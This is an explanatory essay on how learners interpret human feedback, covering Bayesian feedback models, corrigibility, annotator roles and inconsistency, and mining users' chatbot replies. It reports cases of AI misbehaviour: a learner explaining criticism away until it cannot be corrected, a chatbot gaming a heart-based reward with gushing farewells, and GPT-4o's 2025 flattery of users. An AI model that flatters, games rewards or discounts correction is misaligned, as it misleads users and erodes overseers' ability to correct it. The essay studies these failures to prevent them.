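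When β is 1, the formula matches the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. For rewards and punishments, it accounts for what the person expected. If the robot's behaviour is worth 4 and the person expected 3, the chance of a +1 is 73%. If the person expected 6, the chance falls to 12%.

A learner can also understand an instruction better by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The kind of feedback a person chooses is informative for the same reason. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a small correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a *meta-choice*.

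If feedback signals are independent once the reward is known, a robot can combine different kinds of them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also ask for whichever kind should be most informative. In the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful to ask for at first, and comparisons were better for later refinements.

Evaluation, guidance and expectation all fit this framework, but encouragement doesn't. The robot would infer from praise for a failed attempt that the person had expected something worse. To represent encouragement, the designer would have to link each signal to what the person thinks the robot will do after receiving it. The framework also uses β to represent all human error, which describes random mistakes better than a consistent habit such as generosity.

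Researchers still use the framework, sometimes in a simpler form. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback but links a numerical rating only to the behaviour being rated and leaves out what the person expected. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select informative feedback across several environments.

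### Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching

The more a learner infers from a signal, the more it depends on its model of the person. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that model is wrong. They use "literal" in their own sense. A *literal person* just does the task, while a *pedagogic person* acts to inform the robot. A *literal robot* assumes the person is just doing the task, while a *pragmatic robot* (which they also call pedagogic) assumes the person is teaching. Both robots infer the goal with Bayes' rule, so neither uses the literal reading of feedback.

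Suppose a robot sees someone walk along a pavement beside a lawn and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either route equally often, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, infers a 67% probability that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, is nearly certain that grass is forbidden, but this confidence is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

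Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, U:

U(pedagogic person, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pragmatic robot)

Each step in the ranking follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. By the definition of successful teaching, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The ranking doesn't determine which robot is better for a mixed population, because that depends on how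 many people teach.

They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing it. The robots had to work out which colours were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

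Part of the explanation is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the model predicts. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of people in the teaching group, while the literal model fit better for 90% of people outside it. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot still did better than the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody had identified. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help.

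Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Nine people each have one of two goals, and three of the nine take the same ambiguous action. Two of those three have goal B. In an accurate model, a third of the people with either goal take this action, so a learner that assumes the goals are equally common gives B a probability of 50%. An inaccurate model raises the share for goal B to two thirds. The learner then gives B a probability of 67%, which matches the data. This works only because the learner was wrong to assume the goals were equally common. Six of the nine people had goal B, and a learner that started from that proportion would do better with the accurate model.

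The experiment used demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings. Still, a model of rater intent that fits past ratings well may not help a machine better estimate what raters want.

### A robot that the person cannot correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot is also risky, because it can become impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two to build one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

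Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 25%, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted B would have done this half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%, and the robot completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top instead. If the robot's initial probability for A is below a third, no move by the person will get A built.

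A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that rules out A. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for A. If a quarter of people really do want A, the robots build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is just building | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person who is teaching | 75% | 100% |

These results fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the ranking leaves out that the pragmatic robot is better overall if more than a third of people teach. The literal robot also fails everyone who wants A, despite its 75%.

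Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. The robot responds more to what people do, but it can respond wrongly. For example, someone who wants B but happens to start at the side will get A. The result also applies only to tasks in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action. In a longer task, a literal robot might recover after further corrections.

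### Explaining criticism away

Inferring intent can also make a learner harder to correct. Suppose the robot with two buttons is already 95% sure that its step was right, and the trainer presses the negative button. If the robot treated the press as evaluation, its confidence would fall to 68%. If it considers all three possible intentions, its confidence falls only to 84%, because it partly attributes the press to an intention other than evaluation. The probability it gives to evaluation drops from 60% to 40%.

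Persistent criticism still works in this example. If the trainer has the same intention throughout, the robot's confidence falls below 50% after three negative presses, compared with two for a purely evaluative robot. The danger is greater if the robot can also revise the numbers in the table, because it might conclude that this trainer criticises good and bad steps equally often, after which no amount of criticism would matter. Designers can prevent this by using outside data to set limits on those numbers. They can also keep the program that interprets feedback separate from the one the feedback trains, so that training can't reward a convenient interpretation.

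### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Even with unlimited feedback, a learner can't infer what a rater wants without some assumption about how the rater behaves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, which any reward could produce with a suitable planner.

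Suppose a rater praises 90% of short answers and 10% of long ones. The rater may want short answers and usually praise what they want, or want long answers and usually praise what they don't want. Either kind of rater would produce the same ratings.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this preference does not help. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it.

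I-SABL has the same problem. If there are only two possible actions, swapping which one is correct and changing the teacher's error rate from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the probability of every reward, punishment and silence unchanged. I-SABL can infer a teacher's strategy only because its designers assume that teachers are usually right.

More plausible explanations can be just as hard to tell apart. If a rater praises 80% of a robot's steps, the rater may be evaluating them as in the first table, with the robot right about 88% of the time. Or the rater may be encouraging the robot, in which case we can't learn anything about its steps from the praise.

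Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misjudge their own experience. Suppose an option works 60% of the time, but a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option then seems to work 80% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option actually works 80% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which user is biased.

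Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. This test may not work when the bias doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to the failures just as an unbiased user does.

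### Where the missing assumptions can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A machine needs some of the same assumptions, and it can safely start with the assumption that people usually praise what they like.

Studies of raters can supply more precise numbers, such as how often trainers praise a failing robot or stay silent after a mistake. But these numbers may not apply to a new group, since the dog trainers and the online workers differed greatly. Individuals also vary. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people used from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar scores. Designers can therefore test each rater by mixing in a few examples whose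 quality they already know. If the rater praises a third of the bad examples, the learner can use that rate without knowing whether the rater was kind or careless.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's irrationality made the reward easier to infer once the learner modelled it correctly. An incorrect model can hinder learning even in simple systems. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point to simulations in which algorithms learned reliably only if the feedback was of the kind they assumed.

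The learner can also ask the rater what a signal meant. If the robot in the first example asks whether a positive press was about its last step, a "yes" raises the probability that the step was right from 71% to 90%, and a "no" lowers it to 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to answers too, because they are also behaviour, but it is much safer to assume that people usually answer such a question honestly than to guess what they meant by a button press. Questions take up the rater's time, so the learner should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

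A learner can also state its guess about what the teacher means and let the teacher correct it. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a program a rule for sorting cards. The program estimated what the teacher thought it had learned. When this differed from what it had actually learned, it made remarks such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and named another rule that was still possible. In data from 30 people, teachers chose significantly more informative cards with this program than with versions that did not model the teacher's beliefs. The task had clear rules and a single right answer, so it was much easier to discuss than most of what people teach chatbots.

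When asking is impractical, the learner can keep several interpretations open. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that feedback may concern a single action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help the person wants. It adds that a learner must recognise when it cannot represent what someone is trying to teach it. A designer could therefore add a "none of these" row to the table of intentions, so that a puzzling signal changes the learner's estimates only slightly.

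The learner can account for this uncertainty during training by weighting each signal by the strength of its evidence. With the numbers in the first example, praise would count about 40% as much as it would if every press were an evaluation, and criticism about 58% as much. The learner also needs to be more certain when a mistake could do more harm. A robot that is 71% sure a step was right can reasonably repeat it when stacking blocks, but should ask first if the step was cutting a cable.

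## What ratings of language models stand for

Inferring intent from ratings requires knowing what raters are usually doing, and for language models that depends on who the raters are. Companies pay annotators to score or compare answers under written instructions. Users click, reply and rephrase because they want something from the chatbot, and few are trying to teach it.

### Whose standard does an annotator use?

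An annotator rating a language model's answer needs a standard to judge it by, and the instructions often leave open whose standard that should be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

In the first role, *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, *evidence*, they supply information the designers lack about facts or a community's views. In the third, *authority*, they represent the public and decide how the model should behave. The designers then have a reason to follow the annotators' decisions because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think those decisions are wrong.

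Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a line from a popular song, and the chatbot quotes it, including a slur. Ten annotators rate the answer for offensiveness. Seven find it acceptable and three do not.

| | Extension | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the annotators | Does this answer break company policy? | Would most people find this answer offensive? | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? |
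| Whom to ask | People who tend to judge as the designers do | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample of the public |
| What the 7–3 split means | Some annotators have misread the policy | Opinion is divided, and the proportion is worth keeping | The vote is 7 to 3, and a majority may settle it |
| Who may overrule the annotators | The designers, whenever they disagree | The designers, if they have better evidence | Not the designers merely because they disagree |

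Annotators judging whether an answer gave the right dose of a medicine would be giving evidence about a fact. The designers should then ask experts, and if the experts disagreed, some of them would be wrong. For the song, Coyne recommends asking about community standards. Coyne would leave the chatbot's tone mostly to the designers, but would give representative annotators authority over whether the chatbot takes sides in political controversies.

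Real projects often mix these roles. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This is extension, but some of their instructions only asked annotators to make sure the outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator could take "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by public opinion or in their own view. Coyne calls the result *fragmentation*, in which the reward model learns from answers to different questions, and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

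A rating is an evaluation when it is treated as extension or evidence, but it is closer to guidance when it is treated as authority. For example, a verdict that the chatbot should not repeat slurs is a decision about its future answers.

The best objection to Coyne concerns the third role, authority. The designers recruit the annotators, write the question, choose how to combine the votes, and decide which role applies. Authority that they can grant and withdraw at will looks much like extension. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to make their own decisions. The example shows that such authority is possible, but a law usually protects an independent agency. Annotators would have comparable protection only if the company committed to accepting the result before seeing it, and few annotators could find out whether it had kept that commitment.

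### Ratings with no preference behind them

Each of these roles assumes that the annotator has reached a judgement, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have not. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. People without a judgement still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

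The researchers sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is a rating from someone with no preference about the item. A *constructed preference* is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change with the wording. A *measurement artefact* comes from misreading the task or the scale. The rest are genuine preferences, though some are still unsettled.

To tell them apart, the researchers propose giving annotators the same item twice, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, or comparing ratings of several items on one theme. They applied the first test to PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, and found 44 cases in which the same annotator gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed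 preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One annotator typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the researchers counted the scores as a constructed preference.

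These shares describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference. PRISM shows people answers from several models, so the greeting's score of 10 may instead have meant "the dullest of these greetings". The rater's standard would then have changed between occasions, which makes this a case of expectation rather than of no preference.

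For the rewording test, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

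The paper's most striking result is that leaving out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result does not use repeated or reworded items. It uses a different measure:

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 0 means the annotator rates everything in a theme, such as self-harm, about equally. A ratio near 1 means those ratings vary as much as a random selection would, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

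The best objection is that a careful annotator can also have a high ratio. Suppose the self-harm theme contains three questions from worried parents who want to remove dangerous objects, and three requests for methods. Annotator A gives all six a harm rating of 90. Annotator B gives the parents' questions 10 and the requests for methods 90. A's variance is 0 and B's is 1,600. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,600, A's ratio is 0 and B's is 1. The filter would remove B, who distinguished the parents' questions from the requests for methods, and the average rating for the parents' questions would rise from 50 to 90.

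This could also help explain why the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers take that gap as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements too permissive, but people who rate whole themes as harmful would look consistent on this measure.

The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. This weakens the result, because some verdicts evidently change whichever half remains. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

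The repeated and reworded items are therefore better evidence than the 18.6%. They show that some ratings are unstable, but not how much the instability distorts a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

### Mining users' replies

Users rarely press a rating button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. So developers look for judgements in what users write next.

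*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that does this for a coding assistant. Qwen is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The conversations came from senior software engineers at the company who used the assistant in their daily work. A language model judge reads each conversation and labels every user message as a reaction to the assistant's previous response.

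*Polarity* records whether the reaction was positive, neutral or negative. *Confidence* records how clear the reaction was. *User fairness* records whether the user's verdict was reasonable. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to rename a function, then writes "no, revert it" after the assistant does exactly that. The judge should label the polarity negative and the verdict unreasonable. It must also point to the words that support each label, and choose "neutral" when in doubt.

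The fairness label separates what the user expressed from whether the assistant did well. Most of the systems in earlier sections merge the two into one number. However, the judge sees only the conversation, and an engineer who reverses a request may have just learned something outside it that makes the reversal sensible.

After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. They criticised the assistant almost six times as often as they praised it, whereas about 70% of the rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. A designer who assumed that these engineers gave feedback like robot trainers would badly misjudge both their praise and their neutral messages. A satisfied engineer usually moves on to the next task, so a neutral message is probably more likely to mean approval than disapproval, like silence from a teacher who mostly punishes.

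*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports much more frequent feedback in about 100 conversations that researchers labelled by hand. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages from people comparing chatbots, and in 30 of 34 from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 109 of 111. The researchers counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, while the Qwen judge chose "neutral" in doubtful cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked.

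Praise was rare in these conversations too, and it was not always a sign of a good answer. The messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, and others used praise to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. A model trained to treat such praise as a sign of quality would learn to comply with these requests.

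### Does training on replies help?

The same study tried the simplest approach, training models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. When trained on data from people comparing chatbots, the open model Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on a benchmark of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder benchmark. Mistral-7B improved on both benchmarks when trained on everyday conversations.

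The Qwen Team had more success with a finer-grained method, which divides a conversation into the stretches of work between user messages. Training raises the probability of stretches that users approved of, lowers the probability of those they criticised, and has the model imitate the neutral ones. Compared with imitating all stretches equally, this raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test. The model also wasted less effort on tasks it failed to solve.

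Discarding the criticised stretches of work made the model worse. It solved an average of 37.2% of tasks across three tests, compared with 41.8% when it imitated every stretch equally. Giving criticised stretches 80% of the normal weight, and approved stretches slightly more than normal, raised the result to 44.4%. A user may object to one mistake in a long piece of competent work, and discarding the whole piece prevents the model from learning from the rest. The exact figures deserve some caution, since halving the weight of criticised stretches gave 35.1%, worse than removing them.

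The training formulas use only polarity, so these experiments do not test the fairness label. A useful next experiment would leave out criticism that the judge labeled unreasonable and test whether the model improved further.

Some researchers try to learn preferences from behavior that users don't intend as feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 paid workers, who asked chatbots 1,336 questions. Adding these traces to a text-only reward model raised its accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. Such signals avoid the problem of polite or strategic feedback, but a reader may look at a paragraph for a long time because it is interesting or because it is confusing. The workers also differed greatly in how they moved their eyes and mouse.

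### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's messages would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week. The 99.9% of messages without a heart all counted as negative examples, whatever the user's reason for not giving one.

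They then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a test with real users, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts. From a starting rate of 0.1% of messages, that is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Its tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, as a warm goodbye. When the researchers weighted hearts too heavily, the chatbot began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A heart on a farewell may be thanks for the whole conversation, but taken literally, it is a rating of the farewell.

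Something similar happened on a larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version, released over 24 and 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should and changed the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

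This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how training can favor flattery without anyone rewarding it on purpose. A user plans to leave a secure job for a doubtful business. The main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.48. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. The user may be honestly reporting that they enjoyed the answer, but training uses the thumbs-up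 as evidence that the answer was good.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one likely cause of the flattery, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much they contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company mentions other possible contributors, including the feature that lets ChatGPT remember earlier conversations.

Thumbs ratings may also have helped to hide the flattery. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared it with the old one on measures that included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. These users seemed to like it. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs will favour a flattering model too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response over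 the experts' impressions.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said problems such as deception or a troubling personality could now block a release even when user tests looked good. It also added tests for flattery, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

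Asking people a month later whether the business advice had helped would be better than asking whether they liked it at the time. But the company would need to measure satisfaction carefully, because a flattering chatbot could still do well if the company counted only how often people came back.

### What can a choice between two answers mean?

A comparison is less ambiguous than a thumbs-up because the rater has to consider an alternative, but it doesn't record the reason for the choice.

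| Meaning | What a choice of A over B can convey | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A is better than B | Whether A is good, and in what respect |
| Guidance | Answer more like A than like B | How to improve A, or a third answer that would beat both |
| Expectation | Which answer did better against what the rater expected of each | The standard itself, which cancels out if it is the same for both |
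| Encouragement | Nothing, if the rater is equally kind to both | Whether uneven kindness, and not quality, decided the choice |

Comparisons are best suited to judging answers relative to each other. Even then, the rater may judge either the result or the decision behind it. For example, one chatbot may guess a date correctly while another checks a source that turns out to be wrong. A rater who judges by the result would prefer the first answer, and that preference might teach a model to guess.

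Raters can also use a comparison to give guidance that nobody asked for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their ratings when they believed a machine would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, a rater might find a rude joke funnier but choose the polite one because they think chatbots should be polite. A developer would then wrongly conclude from the data that the polite joke was funnier.

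### Writing the meaning into the instructions

Developers can settle some of these questions before anyone rates an answer. Coyne recommends splitting a general judgement such as "harmless" into separate qualities, and choosing the annotators and wording for each. Three groups could then rate the song lyric, one for company policy, one for offence to the public, and one for whether the chatbot should be able to quote it at all. This costs more than a single rating, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the results when they conflict.

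The instructions should also tell raters whether they are describing something or deciding how the model should behave. Developers who want to know which joke is funnier should ask exactly that and avoid drawing attention to what the model will learn. But if they want representatives of the public to decide what a chatbot may joke about, those raters need to know that their answers will shape what it does.

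A rating form needs a separate space for guidance, such as a box for what the next answer should do differently, and an option for having no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". Without that option, an annotator with no preference between two greetings has to invent one. The researchers also suggest repeating a small set of items, which is an easy way to check whether a new instruction has made ratings more stable.

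Users will not read instructions before pressing a button, but developers can change the button to ask "Was this correct?" and "Did you enjoy this?" separately, since a thumbs-up combines the two meanings. Each extra question would probably reduce the number of people who respond, so it makes sense to ask only some users and use their answers to estimate what an ordinary thumbs-up usually means.

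Better wording has a limited effect on ratings. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question, people's choices shifted slightly or not measurably. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* shows that experts may disagree widely even when given detailed instructions. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, using a shared rubric that the researchers had calibrated. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a statistic where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most harm.

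Low agreement on such a scale can mean that the responses were of similar quality, because raters then have little to agree about. But the psychiatrists also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to cultural background.

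The study shows that people can understand an instruction, follow it carefully and still mean different things by the same number. If one psychiatrist gives a response 2 because it does not direct the person to emergency help, and another gives it 5 because it keeps them talking, the average is 3.5, which reflects neither view. The developers would have to choose between the two approaches or keep both ratings. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.
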